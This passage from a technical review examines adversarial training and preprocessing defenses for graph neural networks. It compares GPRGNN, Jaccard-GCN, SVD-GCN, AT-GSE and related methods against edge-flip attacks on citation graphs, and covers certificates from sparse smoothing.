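The GAT did better than the GCN on all four graphs, which contradicts Gosch and colleagues' statement that an adversarially trained GAT "is not more robust than a GCN". Their statement roughly fits the LR-BCD results on three of the graphs, but none of the PR-BCD results.

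The table supports a broad version of their explanation, since the networks that can adjust how they use neighbors mostly did better than the two that can't. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial training could also make graph transformers much more robust. These networks use learned attention weights to combine information from all the nodes in a graph, not just from neighbors. Foth and colleagues attribute the improvement to the networks' flexibility, which fits the same explanation. The support is not independent, though, because three of the five authors also worked on the GPRGNN experiments.

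ChebNetII's results are a problem for the narrower claim about diffusion. It can form the same filters as GPRGNN, yet it trailed GPRGNN by 6.5 to 15.9 points. On Cora it was slightly worse than APPNP, whose filter is fixed. One of its Cora results also suggests unstable training. With LR-BCD as the training attack, its average clean accuracy was 6.7 points below the GCN's, with a standard error of 9.6.

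It is therefore not enough for a network to be able to represent a robust filter; training must also find it. ChebNetII also differed from GPRGNN in that it had no self-connections and randomly dropped 80% of the feature values during training, whereas GPRGNN dropped 20% in its MLP. Any of these differences could have affected the results. Training GPRGNN with its diffusion weights frozen would isolate the effect of learning those weights.

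### What happened on the arXiv graph

The arXiv graph gives the cleanest measurement of adversarial training because all its training papers have true labels. Pseudo-labels would have added nothing, so Gosch and colleagues did not use self-training. The split follows publication dates, and the test set is much larger than for the other graphs. The training budget was 5%. The next table shows accuracy in percent.

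| Network and training | Clean | LR-BCD, 5% | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP, ordinary | 70.6 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 46.9 |
| APPNP, trained with LR-BCD | 68.2 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 50.4 |
| APPNP, trained with PR-BCD | 68.2 | 55.4 | 52.6 | 44.7 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 71.9 | 54.6 | 52.3 | 50.3 |
| GPRGNN, trained with LR-BCD | 70.9 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 48.4 |
| GPRGNN, trained with PR-BCD | 70.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 44.4 |

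Adversarial training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy by 1.2 points under a 10% LR-BCD attack, but lowered it by 1.9 points under PR-BCD and by a point on clean data. Training with PR-BCD was worse: it lowered accuracy by 5.9 points under PR-BCD, the same attack used in training.

APPNP, whose diffusion weights are fixed, gained 5.6 points under LR-BCD and ended up slightly ahead of GPRGNN. So on this graph, learnable diffusion did not make adversarial training more effective. It did help without adversarial training, where GPRGNN was more accurate than APPNP in every column.

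Gosch and colleagues nevertheless present the arXiv results as a success. They report that training GPRGNN with a 10% budget doubled the number of edge changes an attacker needed to push its accuracy below an MLP's. A small gain in accuracy could explain this, because accuracy falls slowly in that range as the number of changes grows. The ordinary GPRGNN lost only 2.3 points between budgets of 5% and 10%, so a gain of a point or two can make up for the accuracy lost to many more changes.

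They suggest that the graph's structure explains the weaker results, since even a 1% budget allows many changes on a graph this large and does a lot of damage. The training attack may also be too weak. In its 20 steps, it would search less than half a percent of arXiv's node pairs, a far smaller share than on Cora ML. But a weak attack can't be the whole explanation, because training with the same attack helped APPNP.

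Besides lacking pseudo-labels, the arXiv test has far more labeled papers and a stricter limit per node than the other tests, so it doesn't prove that the gains on the smaller graphs depended on self-training. *EvA*'s results on Cora ML suggest that they did not. The arXiv test does show that a gain on graphs with a few thousand nodes doesn't always carry over to a large one.

### What a certificate guarantees

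Unlike surviving an attack, a certificate proves, within limits, that a network is robust. To obtain certificates, Gosch and colleagues used sparse smoothing, which makes many random copies of the graph. For each copy, it deletes each existing edge with a probability of 60% and adds each missing edge with a probability of 1%. The network classifies a paper in every copy, and a majority vote determines the paper's final class.

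If the majority is large enough, no small attack can overturn it. Suppose an attacker deletes one edge. Before the attack, 40% of the copies contained that edge, and afterwards only 1% do. In the worst case, the correct votes came from the copies that are now rare. If the correct class had a vote share of $p$, at least

$$0.01 + \frac{0.99}{0.6}\,(p - 0.4)$$

of the votes remain correct. The first term is what is left of the 40%. The second covers the other correct votes, whose copies have become more common. The result stays above one half if $p$ is above 0.70, and this holds whichever edge the attacker deletes and however the network works.

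| Changes to withstand | Required vote share |
|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 70% |
| 5 deletions | 96% |
| 1 addition | 83% |
| 3 additions | 99% |

Additions require a larger majority because a particular false edge is very rare in the original copies but common after the attack. The vote share has to be estimated, which raises the required majority slightly. Gosch and colleagues used 100,000 random copies and a 5% significance level for this estimate.

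Certified accuracy is the share of test papers for which the vote is both correct and guaranteed. The next table gives the percentages for Citeseer.

| Network | Vote correct, no guarantee | Up to 3 additions | Up to 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GCN, trained with LR-BCD | 35.3 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Soft Median | 63.5 | 62.0 | 62.3 |
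| GPRGNN, trained with LR-BCD | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| GPRGNN, trained with PR-BCD | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.7 |

For about 70% of the test papers, no attacker who adds at most three edges or deletes at most five can change the retrained GPRGNN's correct vote. The guarantee covers each paper separately and applies only to the vote, not to a single prediction on the original graph. Three additions are also far fewer than the roughly 90 changes in the attack experiments. GPRGNN also had the highest certified accuracy on Cora and Cora ML, where training with PR-BCD gave 74.8% and 79.0% for three additions.

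These figures are weak evidence of how well a network uses edges. Citeseer has about 3,700 edges and 2.2 million pairs of papers, so an average copy keeps about 1,500 true edges and adds about 22,000 false ones. In such a copy, a paper has roughly 21 false neighbors and one or two true ones. This lowers the ordinary GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3% before any attack, while a network that relies mainly on a paper's own words loses little accuracy. An MLP ignores edges, so it would make the same prediction in every copy, and its certified accuracy would equal its clean accuracy for any number of edge changes.

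Gosch and colleagues report no certificates for networks with self-training alone, so we also can't tell from the certificates how much of the robustness comes from pseudo-labels and how much from adversarial training. The difference between the two versions of GPRGNN in the table is the joint effect of both.

A certificate also assumes that the graph it starts from differs from the true one by at most the stated number of changes. *EvA* attacked this assumption on Cora ML by searching for edge changes that minimize the number of predictions with a guarantee. Against a GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD, an attack with a 5% budget lowered certified accuracy for three deletions below the accuracy of an MLP. The accuracy of the vote stayed about the same, so a defender who checked only that figure would not have noticed the attack.

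## Did adversarial training withstand adaptive attacks better than preprocessing?

A defender can clean the graph before the GNN uses it, instead of changing how the GNN trains. This is called preprocessing, and it takes very little time. Ngo and colleagues trained one such defense on Cora in about a second. The published results favor adversarial training over two preprocessing methods, clearly over SVD-GCN and less clearly over Jaccard-GCN. But the results come from separate studies, because the main study of preprocessing under adaptive attacks did not include adversarial training.

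### Two ways to clean a graph

Wu, Wang and colleagues noticed that attacks tend to link papers with little in common. Their 2019 defense, Jaccard-GCN, therefore deletes every edge whose Jaccard coefficient is at or below a threshold, then runs an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. The coefficient is the number of words two papers share divided by the number of words that occur in at least one of them. Two papers with 20 words each, five of them shared, have a coefficient of 5/35, or 0.14.

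SVD-GCN, which Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues proposed in 2020, ignores the words and looks at the overall pattern of edges. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 for every pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest, and SVD-GCN keeps only the first $r$:

$$A = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top \;\approx\; \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top.$$

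Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of pattern $k$, and the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ describe which nodes take part in it. The GCN then uses this low-rank approximation instead of the original graph. The designers chose this method because Nettack, an attack on single nodes, mostly disturbs the weak patterns.

SVD-GCN removes edges that don't fit the graph's strongest patterns, whether or not they are harmful. Suppose a small graph has two separate clusters, each with one hub paper linked to nine others. Four patterns reproduce this graph exactly. If an attacker links two outlying papers, one from each cluster, the best approximation with four patterns keeps that edge at about 25% of its strength, but it would keep a false edge between the two hubs at full strength.

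### Seven defenses under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defenses into categories and picked seven, usually the most cited in each category, before they ran any experiments. Along with Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN, they tested GRAND, Soft Median and three others:

- ProGNN learns a cleaned version of the graph together with the network's weights.
- GNNGuard gives less weight to edges between nodes with dissimilar descriptions, and does so again in every layer.
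- RGCN describes each node by a range of values instead of a single one, and relies less on the uncertain ones.

The experiments used two citation graphs and five random splits. The attacks covered evasion and poisoning, and targeted either single nodes or the whole test set.

They tailored attacks to each defense's mechanism. Where part of the defense gives no useful gradient, the attacker replaces it with a smooth approximation during the search, then tests the result on the intact defense. The first working attack took about half an hour to develop for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN.

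Measured robustness was about 40% lower on average under these attacks than under transferred ones. This figure doesn't refer to percentage points of accuracy. For attacks on the whole test set, it refers to an area,

$$\int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db,$$

where $c(b)$ is the defense's accuracy at budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of an MLP, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the defense becomes no better than the MLP. Suppose accuracy falls in a straight line and reaches the MLP's level at a budget of 10% under a transferred attack, but at 6% under an adaptive one. The area is then 40% smaller. Beyond $b_0$, a defender would do better to throw the edges away, so the measure stops there.

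SVD-GCN did worst. On the graph that the study calls Cora ML, its accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker changed 2% of the edges, or about 100. The damaging edges mostly connected papers that already had many links, like the two hubs in the example. The paper that introduced SVD-GCN had reported much milder damage from an attack that took the defense into account, so an adaptive attack can also be too weak to reveal a defense's failure.

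Jaccard-GCN didn't collapse, but it gained little or nothing over a plain GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues plot this result without printing the values. They write that almost half of the seven defenses did worse than the GCN and that most of the others made no meaningful difference. They credit only GRAND and Soft Median with keeping some robustness. They also built a version of Jaccard-GCN for the arXiv graph, whose features are not simple word lists. This version resisted a transferred attack somewhat but did slightly worse than the GCN under an adaptive one, in a test with a single random seed.

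The filter fails because it leaves an attacker too many choices. In this study, it deleted only edges between papers with no words in common. Suppose each paper contains 18 words drawn at random from Cora's vocabulary of 1,433. About 20% of all pairs would then share at least one word, so on a graph of 2,485 papers, an attacker with a budget of 100 changes could choose from more than 600,000 pairs. Raising the threshold would remove more of these pairs, but also more genuine citations. In the study, successful attacks on Jaccard-GCN linked papers of the same class about as often as attacks on the plain GCN did, so the filter did not force the attacker to use less harmful edges.

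Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned both the GCN and the defenses for robustness, so the defenses had to beat a stronger baseline than in most papers. The results may still overstate the defenses' robustness more than the GCN's, because researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN. Its measured accuracy is probably close to its true worst case, while a better attack on one of the newer defenses might do more harm.

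### Why the study left out adversarial training

Mujkanovic and colleagues give three reasons for leaving out adversarial training:

1. It needs a clean graph, which a defender facing a poisoning attack doesn't have.
2. An adaptive poisoning attack on it would be very expensive, because the attacker would have to compute gradients through all the attacks made during training.
3. Adversarial training against edge changes was still an unsolved problem, and its reported gains came from other techniques such as self-training.

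The first two reasons concern only poisoning, so they would not have prevented an evasion test. The third was a fair description of the field in 2022 and a reason to expect a poor result, but it is not evidence of one. The study therefore does not measure how well adversarial training works.

### Joining the two studies

Anyone arguing that adversarial training withstands adaptive attacks better than preprocessing has to combine this study with the later experiments by Gosch and colleagues, but the two differ in almost every choice that affects a score.

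| | Study of preprocessing | Study of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Test nodes during training | In the graph | Absent |
| Labeled training nodes | 10% of all nodes | 20 per class |
| Share of nodes used for testing | 80% | 10% |
| Random splits | 5 | 3 |
| Largest budget for attacks on the whole test set | 15% of all edges | 25%, relative to the test nodes' edges |
| GCN baseline | Tuned for robustness | Ordinary settings |
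| Pseudo-labels for the main defense | No | Yes |

The two studies seem to use different graphs under the name Cora ML. The one in the preprocessing study has 2,485 nodes and 1,433 word features, while the one used for adversarial training has 2,810 nodes. Cora also has 1,433 features, so the smaller graph is probably the largest connected component of Cora. Gosch and colleagues' Cora experiment is therefore a better match for it than their Cora ML experiment.

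The budgets also have to be converted to changes per test paper before they can be compared. In the study of preprocessing, a 2% budget gives about 100 changes for nearly 2,000 test papers, or one change for every 20. In the Cora experiment on adversarial training, a 25% budget gives about 127 changes for roughly 250 test papers, or one for every two. The retrained GPRGNN therefore faced about ten times as many changes per test paper as SVD-GCN, yet it kept 66.3% accuracy under the stronger of the two main attacks, while SVD-GCN fell below 24%. The differences in setup are unlikely to explain a gap that large, especially since the test on unseen nodes is harder to pass by memorization.

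The case against Jaccard-GCN is weaker because it depends on comparing each defense's lead over a GCN, and the two GCNs were not equally strong. Indirect evidence suggests that the retrained GPRGNN should also beat Jaccard-GCN if the ranking carries over between the studies, since GRAND and Soft Median held up best among the seven defenses and GPRGNN beat both on shared splits of Citeseer. But the ranking in the first study changed with the graph. For example, GRAND did well on Citeseer and less well on the other graph.

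Adversarial training also accounts for only part of GPRGNN's lead. Much of the lead comes from pseudo-labels and learnable diffusion, which Jaccard-GCN lacked. A defender could combine both with Jaccard-GCN's preprocessing, since deleting edges in advance works with any network.

A fair experiment would test four versions of GPRGNN, all with pseudo-labels: one with neither defense, one with the Jaccard filter, one with adversarial training, and one with both. It would run a separate adaptive attack against each version on the same unseen nodes. Combining the defenses would need little extra work because an edge that the filter deletes has a gradient of zero, so the search during training would concentrate on the edges that remain.

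### What the 2026 benchmark compares

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is large enough to have included a direct comparison of adversarial training and preprocessing. It covers seven attacks, nine defenses and six graphs, and required more than 453,000 training runs. For most graphs, the researchers used five random splits with three runs each. In each run, they chose 50 target nodes and let the attacker change one to five edges per target. The test nodes were in the graph during training.

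The benchmark excludes adversarial training. Ngo and colleagues follow the earlier study in leaving it out and say that no clean graph is available under poisoning. But half of their tests are evasion tests, where that reason doesn't apply.

The next table gives the average percentage of target nodes that the attacks flipped on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, for eight of the nine defenses. It combines evasion and poisoning, and lower percentages are better for the defender.

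| Defense | One edge change | Five edge changes |
|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| GCORN | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4 | 43.9 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| RGCN | 28.8 | 55.6 |

GNNGuard is far ahead. GRAND is second in the main text, but RUNG is second in the appendix. RUNG and GCORN were too slow to finish on Pubmed, so their averages cover only two graphs. The benchmark doesn't include SVD-GCN, but it includes GARNET, a later method that also rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns.

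With one edge change, the attacks flipped an average of 24.8% of the targets for Jaccard-GCN. The average for a plain GCN works out at 28.7%. Most of these attacks were transferred, and Jaccard-GCN's filter should work best against an attacker who doesn't know about it, but it prevented only about one in seven of the flips.

The ranking ignores a model's overall accuracy, which matters for any comparison with adversarial training. The researchers chose only targets that a model had classified correctly on the clean graph, then measured the share of predictions that changed. An MLP doesn't use edges, so its rate under evasion would be zero however inaccurate it was. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages where linked pages usually belong to different classes, GNNGuard deleted every edge, and its rate was exactly zero for every attack and budget. A network that learned to ignore edges through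 adversarial training would also do very well on this measure.

GNNGuard's lead is also weak evidence that it can withstand adaptive attacks. In the 2022 study, it was not among the defenses that kept a clear gain, and the attacks that worked on it linked nodes with very similar features. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly against some defended models and call the difference from the transferred version marginal, but they consider attacks tailored to a defense's core mechanism outside their benchmark's scope. GNNGuard removes all edges below a similarity threshold, which can suppress the gradient that PR-BCD uses. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to work around this problem to attack GNNGuard effectively. The benchmark is therefore a reasonable guide to defense against attackers who don't know which defense they face, which is its stated purpose.

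### Could adversarial training merely hide the gradients?

Many defenses have looked robust only because they disrupted the attacker's search. If the gradients of the loss are zero, unstable or misleading, a search that follows them may miss harmful changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues recall that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke seven of nine such image defenses in 2018. SVD-GCN has the same problem, because small edge changes make the gradient of its decomposition very unstable.

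Adversarial training could cause this problem without anyone intending it. Training rewards the network when a 20-step search fails to raise the loss. The training loss is the same whether the search fails because no harmful graph remains within the budget or because harmful graphs have become harder to find.

Hidden gradients are less likely in GPRGNN because the network has no threshold, sorting step or matrix decomposition that would block a gradient. The loss therefore has a well-defined gradient for every possible edge.

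Testing with a longer search gives more direct evidence. Gosch and colleagues trained against 20-step attacks but tested against 400-step ones, and in the tests PR-BCD took another 100 steps to refine its result. If training had only made the network resist short searches, the longer search would probably have found the harmful changes.

The PGD attack considers every pair of nodes at once, whereas PR-BCD considers a random sample. On Citeseer with a 25% budget, PGD lowered the accuracy of a plain GCN to 46.4%, an ordinary GPRGNN to 57.6% and an adversarially trained GPRGNN to 64.8%. The adversarially trained network had a similar accuracy, 64.3%, under PR-BCD in the main experiment, so PR-BCD's random sampling does not explain the network's robustness.

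One of their results looks like a stalled search at first. The next table shows the accuracy on Citeseer of the GPRGNN trained against LR-BCD. Its clean accuracy was 73.7%.

| Attack | 5% budget | 10% budget | 25% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR-BCD | 70.6 | 70.4 | 70.1 |
| PR-BCD | 67.7 | 65.3 | 60.9 |

Under LR-BCD, raising the budget fivefold lowered the network's accuracy by only another half a point. But PR-BCD, which has no limit per node, kept finding changes that harmed the same network as its budget grew. The gradients were therefore usable, and LR-BCD's limit per node probably explains most of why accuracy fell so little.

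The best check is an attack that doesn't use gradients. Gosch and colleagues included one, DICE, but it is very weak. With a 25% budget, it lowered the plain GCN's accuracy by only 4.6 points and the retrained GPRGNN's by 0.6, so it is a poor test of the worst case. The evolutionary search in *EvA* is a much better one. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, it left an ordinary GPRGNN 15.7 points less accurate than PR-BCD did. After adversarial training with LR-BCD, the difference was 10.3 points.

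PR-BCD came closer to matching the evolutionary search after adversarial training, whereas it should have fallen further behind if training had hidden the gradients. The gap also narrowed slightly for a GCN, from 16.5 to 15.0 points. PR-BCD misses many harmful changes, but it missed them before adversarial training too, so the gain from training seems to be real. The certificates also suggest this because their calculation uses no gradients, although they apply only to the majority vote.

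A narrower doubt remains because the attacks PGD, PR-BCD and LR-BCD belong to one family, and Gosch and colleagues used the same loss, the tanh margin, throughout training and testing.

The tanh margin is nearly flat when a prediction is confident, and a network can become more confident without becoming more robust. If the correct class leads by 3, the slope is about 0.01. Doubling all the network's scores changes no predictions, but it raises the lead to 6 and lowers the slope to about 0.00002. That node would then provide almost no signal to guide the search. A penalty on large weights limits this effect in GPRGNN but doesn't rule it out. This would be easy to check by dividing the scores by a constant before the attack or by attacking with a different loss.

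Transferred attacks would be another useful way to check whether the adaptive attack was strong enough. An attack computed against the defended model should normally do more harm than one computed against another model, and Mujkanovic and colleagues found this in 15 of 16 comparisons. If edge changes computed against a plain GCN hurt the retrained GPRGNN more than the changes PR-BCD computed against the GPRGNN itself, the adaptive attack would be too weak. This check matters more for the retrained graph attention network, because PR-BCD already seemed to be a weak attack on it.

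Foth and colleagues extended adaptive tests to five graph transformers in 2024. Parts of these networks don't respond smoothly to edge changes, so ordinary gradient attacks can't be applied to them directly. The researchers replaced those parts with smooth approximations when searching for attacks. Some of the transformers proved extremely fragile, in some cases more so than ordinary GNNs. Adversarial training succeeded on these networks, but the same approximations guided both the attacks and the training, so the doubt about shared attacks remains.

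## Can training use perturbations other than searched edge flips?

PGD, PR-BCD and LR-BCD all find edge changes by following the gradient of the loss, so a model trained with one of them may learn to resist only the changes this kind of search finds. Other methods train on changes to the overall pattern of edges, node features, the model's hidden representations or weights, or computer network traffic. Most of their published tests measure clean accuracy. Among the methods below, only AT-GSE has results on unseen nodes under PR-BCD and LR-BCD, and it usually did better than training with those two attacks.

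### Graph subspace energy

Liu, Liang and colleagues introduced AT-GSE in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks via Graph Subspace Energy Optimization*. Like SVD-GCN, it uses singular value decomposition to split the adjacency matrix into patterns, but it strengthens some of the middle patterns during training instead of removing the weak ones.

A graph with $n$ nodes has $n$ singular values, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_n$, ordered from largest to smallest. The graph subspace energy (GSE) is the sum of those in a chosen range:

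$$\text{GSE}(A, \beta_1, \beta_2) = \sum_{i=k_1+1}^{k_2} \sigma_i(A), \qquad k_1 = \lfloor \beta_1 n \rfloor, \quad k_2 = \lfloor \beta_2 n \rfloor.$$

With $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the range covers all the singular values, and the sum is the older quantity known as graph energy. The four-paper graph gives these values:

| Graph | Singular values | Sum of all four | Sum of the two smallest |
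|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A–C added | 1.62, 1.62, 0.62, 0.62 | 4.47 | 1.24 |
| A–C and B–D added | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| A–B deleted | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues treat this energy as a measure of a graph's stability because they observed that, as attacks on Cora and Citeseer changed more edges, the singular values in part of the range grew and accuracy fell. They leave the theoretical explanation for this link open.

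The link may be partly trivial. The squares of the singular values add up to twice the number of edges, so adding edges tends to raise the energy whether or not they do harm. The published curves cover attacked graphs but not graphs with random extra edges, which would be the natural control. The energy also doesn't depend on words or labels. Adding any one of A–C, A–D, B–C or B–D to the four-paper graph gives the same singular values, although A–C lowers paper A's score to −1.7 and B–D leaves it at +0.25.

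### Training with AT-GSE

AT-GSE adds the energy to the inner part of the min-max problem, with a constant $\gamma$ that sets its importance:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\tilde{A} \in B(A)} \Big\{ \mathcal{L}(\theta, \tilde{A}, X, Y) + \gamma\, \text{GSE}(\tilde{A}, \beta_1, \beta_2) \Big\}.$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the network's usual loss, which depends on the altered adjacency matrix $\tilde{A}$, the features $X$ and the labels $Y$. In practice, training runs as follows:

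1. Train the network on the clean graph for a few epochs.
2. Take a gradient step on the entries of the adjacency matrix to raise the loss.
3. Decompose the result. Keep the $k_1$ strongest patterns as they are, add a constant $\alpha$ to the strength of the next $k_2 - k_1$, and discard the rest.
4. Rebuild the matrix from these patterns and return to step 2 until a stopping rule applies.
5. Update the network's weights on the rebuilt graph, then start a new search in the next epoch.

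The method also alters the validation graph in this way and keeps the weights with the lowest loss on it.

The edge budget limits $\alpha$. If an attacker changes $\Delta$ entries of the matrix, the squared shifts of all the singular values add up to at most $\Delta$. Shifting all $n$ of them by $\alpha$ therefore requires $\alpha \le \sqrt{\Delta/n}$. For 100 changed entries and 1,000 nodes, this limit is about 0.32.

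The rebuilt matrix no longer describes an ordinary graph. Suppose the four-paper graph already contains the false edge A–C, and step 3 adds 0.2 to the graph's two weaker patterns. The edges A–B and C–D then have a strength of 1.09, A–C has 0.94, and B and D, which share no edge, get a connection of −0.14. The published algorithm does not convert the entries back to 0 and 1 or count the changes. The network therefore trains on graphs that no attacker could build, as in Xu and colleagues' original method.

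Exact decomposition is slow, taking 3.9 seconds per epoch on a random graph with 1,000 nodes. LR-BCD needed about 10 seconds per epoch on the arXiv graph, which has 170 times as many nodes, although the hardware may have differed. On Pubmed, exact decomposition ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card.

Liu and colleagues offer two faster approximations. Randomized SVD multiplies the adjacency matrix by a thin random matrix and decomposes the much smaller result, which cut the time on the 1,000-node graph to 0.1 seconds. The Nyström method estimates the whole matrix from a sample of its columns and took 0.05 seconds. The Nyström version then multiplies the estimate by a constant, which changes the strongest patterns as well as the middle ones. Good results with it are therefore weak evidence that the middle patterns matter most.

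### Results on unseen nodes

Liu and colleagues used the inductive split of Gosch and colleagues and averaged over ten runs. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of GPRGNN trained with LR-BCD and with the Nyström version of AT-GSE. The attacks have a 25% budget.

| Graph | Clean, LR-BCD training | Clean, AT-GSE | LR-BCD attack, LR-BCD training | LR-BCD attack, AT-GSE | PR-BCD attack, LR-BCD training | PR-BCD attack, AT-GSE |
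|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.3 | 84.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| Citeseer | 74.4 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Cora ML | 81.4 | 85.3 | 68.9 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 73.8 |
| Pubmed | 75.6 | 79.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| WikiCS | 73.9 | 78.6 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 63.4 | 61.5 |

Training with PR-BCD instead of LR-BCD gave a lower accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons under attack.

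AT-GSE was 2.3 to 4.7 points more accurate on all five clean graphs, which explains most of its lead under LR-BCD. On Cora, for example, it led by 3.4 points before the attack and 3.6 points after. On Pubmed and WikiCS, the attack erased the lead. AT-GSE's advantage in robustness appears mainly under PR-BCD, where its lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.2 points on the first three graphs.

However, on those three graphs PR-BCD reduced the accuracy of the AT-GSE networks less than LR-BCD did. PR-BCD has no limit per node, so its search must have missed harmful changes. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they computed the attacks against each defended network, and attacks computed against a different network could produce this result. The lower of the two accuracies is again the safer estimate. By that measure, AT-GSE beat the better of the two forms of edge-flip training by 5.6 points on Cora,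 5.7 on Citeseer, 9.2 on Cora ML and 1.8 on Pubmed, and trailed it by half a point on WikiCS.

The baselines also raise doubts, because the paper lists the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained GPRGNN on Citeseer as 74.4% in one table and 63.6% in another. A test without self-training is more informative for APPNP, whose clean accuracy was similar with AT-GSE and LR-BCD training. Compared with LR-BCD training, AT-GSE raised APPNP's accuracy from 57.8% to 65.2% under LR-BCD attack and from 54.4% to 60.1% under PR-BCD attack. So AT-GSE probably adds some robustness even without pseudo-labels.

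A simpler version, RndGSE, draws random altered graphs within the budget and trains on the one with the highest energy. Its results raise doubt about whether the gradient search is needed. With 25% of edges changed on Cora, it reached 73.3% under LR-BCD and 70.3% under PR-BCD, better than GPRGNN trained with either attack. On Citeseer, it did slightly worse than LR-BCD training under the LR-BCD attack (65.1%) and far better under PR-BCD (71.6%). The paper reports no training on random graphs chosen without regard to energy, so it is unclear whether the gains come from selecting for energy or from the random changes.

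### Changing the features instead of the edges

Node features are easier to perturb than edges because a training method can shift them by any small amount. Kong, Wu and colleagues designed FLAG, the best-known method of this kind, to improve accuracy on ordinary data (*Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs*, 2020).

FLAG starts each round with small random noise $\delta_1$ on the features and changes it in steps that raise the loss. Each backward pass through the network gives the gradient for both the noise and the weights. FLAG saves the weight gradients from all $M$ steps and applies their average in one update, with $\tau$ as the learning rate:

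$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\tau}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(X + \delta_t),\, y\big).$$

With FLAG, the network learns from weak and strong noise at once, whereas standard adversarial training uses only the final, strongest perturbation. Kong and colleagues used three steps, with larger noise for unlabeled nodes. Training a graph attention network took 91 minutes with FLAG, which ran for fewer epochs, and 88 minutes with ordinary training.

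On a graph of 2.4 million products, FLAG raised that network's test accuracy from 79.5% to 81.8% and a plain MLP's from 61.1% to 62.4%. An MLP ignores edges, so resistance to false edges can't explain its gain. On a protein graph, FLAG lowered a GCN's score from 72.5 to 71.7. Kong and colleagues suspect that feature noise helps when features are discrete, such as lists of words. When they made Cora's features more continuous by adding random noise, adversarial feature training began to reduce clean accuracy. Their experiments measure performance on ordinary test data, not under attack.

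A newer method, SepAT, does aim at robustness, but only to feature changes. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani, 2026) derives the most disruptive feature change for a simplified GCN without nonlinear functions. This change shifts every node's features in the same direction, which depends only on the weights, and shifts well-connected nodes more. SepAT computes the change directly during training, without a search, and penalizes the network if adding or subtracting it alters the output.

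SepAT raised accuracy under the attack it trained for from 16.0% to 41.3% on Cora and from 15.4% to 33.2% on Citeseer, but only from 40.6% to 42.6% on Pubmed. Mafi and colleagues did not test edge changes or feature attacks designed to get around the defense, and their split leaves the test papers in the training graph.

*GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) argued that training on perturbed features is equivalent to training on perturbed edges when the perturbation is small. But even one false edge can be a large perturbation for a node with few neighbors. In the four-paper graph, the edge A–C lowers paper A's first-round score from +1.5 to −2. To produce the same drop by changing only A's features, an attacker would have to move A's own score from +1 to −6, a change that training on small feature noise would never include.

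### Changing hidden representations and weights

Latent adversarial training, which Jin and Zhang proposed in 2019, perturbs the output of the network's first hidden layer. As the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) points out, that output is continuous and already combines features with edges. Perturbing it can therefore substitute for perturbing either one.

Yang and colleagues extended this idea in 2025 with PerturbEmbedding, which can perturb every hidden layer. They present edge, feature and weight perturbations as special cases of it. For an edge change $\Delta_A$, the argument is one line:

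$$(A + \Delta_A)XW = AXW + \Delta_A XW = H + \Delta_H.$$

Here $H$ is the layer's normal output, and $\Delta_H$ is the shift that the edge change causes. Similarly, a feature change shifts the output by $A\Delta_X W$, and a weight change shifts it by $AX\Delta_W$.

The equation holds for one layer, but a false edge acts again in the next one. Suppose a method copies the first-round effect of the false edge A–C by shifting A's hidden score to −2, while the original edges stay in place. In the second round, A averages −2 with B's +1.5 and gets −0.25. With the real false edge, A also receives C's score and falls to −1.7. Yang and colleagues' claim that the perturbations are equivalent is therefore too strong for a network with several rounds, unless the method adds the right shift in every round. The equivalence also fails in the other direction, since most shifts of a hidden layer do not correspond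 to any allowed set of edge changes.

PerturbEmbedding can add random noise or use a small second network that learns to produce harmful noise. In the experiments with GCNs and graph attention networks, it perturbed only the first layer's output, which made it close to latent adversarial training.

Weight perturbation is meant to improve performance on new data, since the attackers considered here can't change a network's weights. It favors weights whose close neighbors also give a low loss, on the theory that these generalize better. Results vary widely. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, an existing weight-perturbation method raised a GCN's clean accuracy on Cora from 87.3% to 88.0% but lowered it on Squirrel from 50.7% to 31.6%. Their own version, with random noise on the weights, raised accuracy on Squirrel to 53.1%, and learned noise on the hidden layer raised it to 56.5%.

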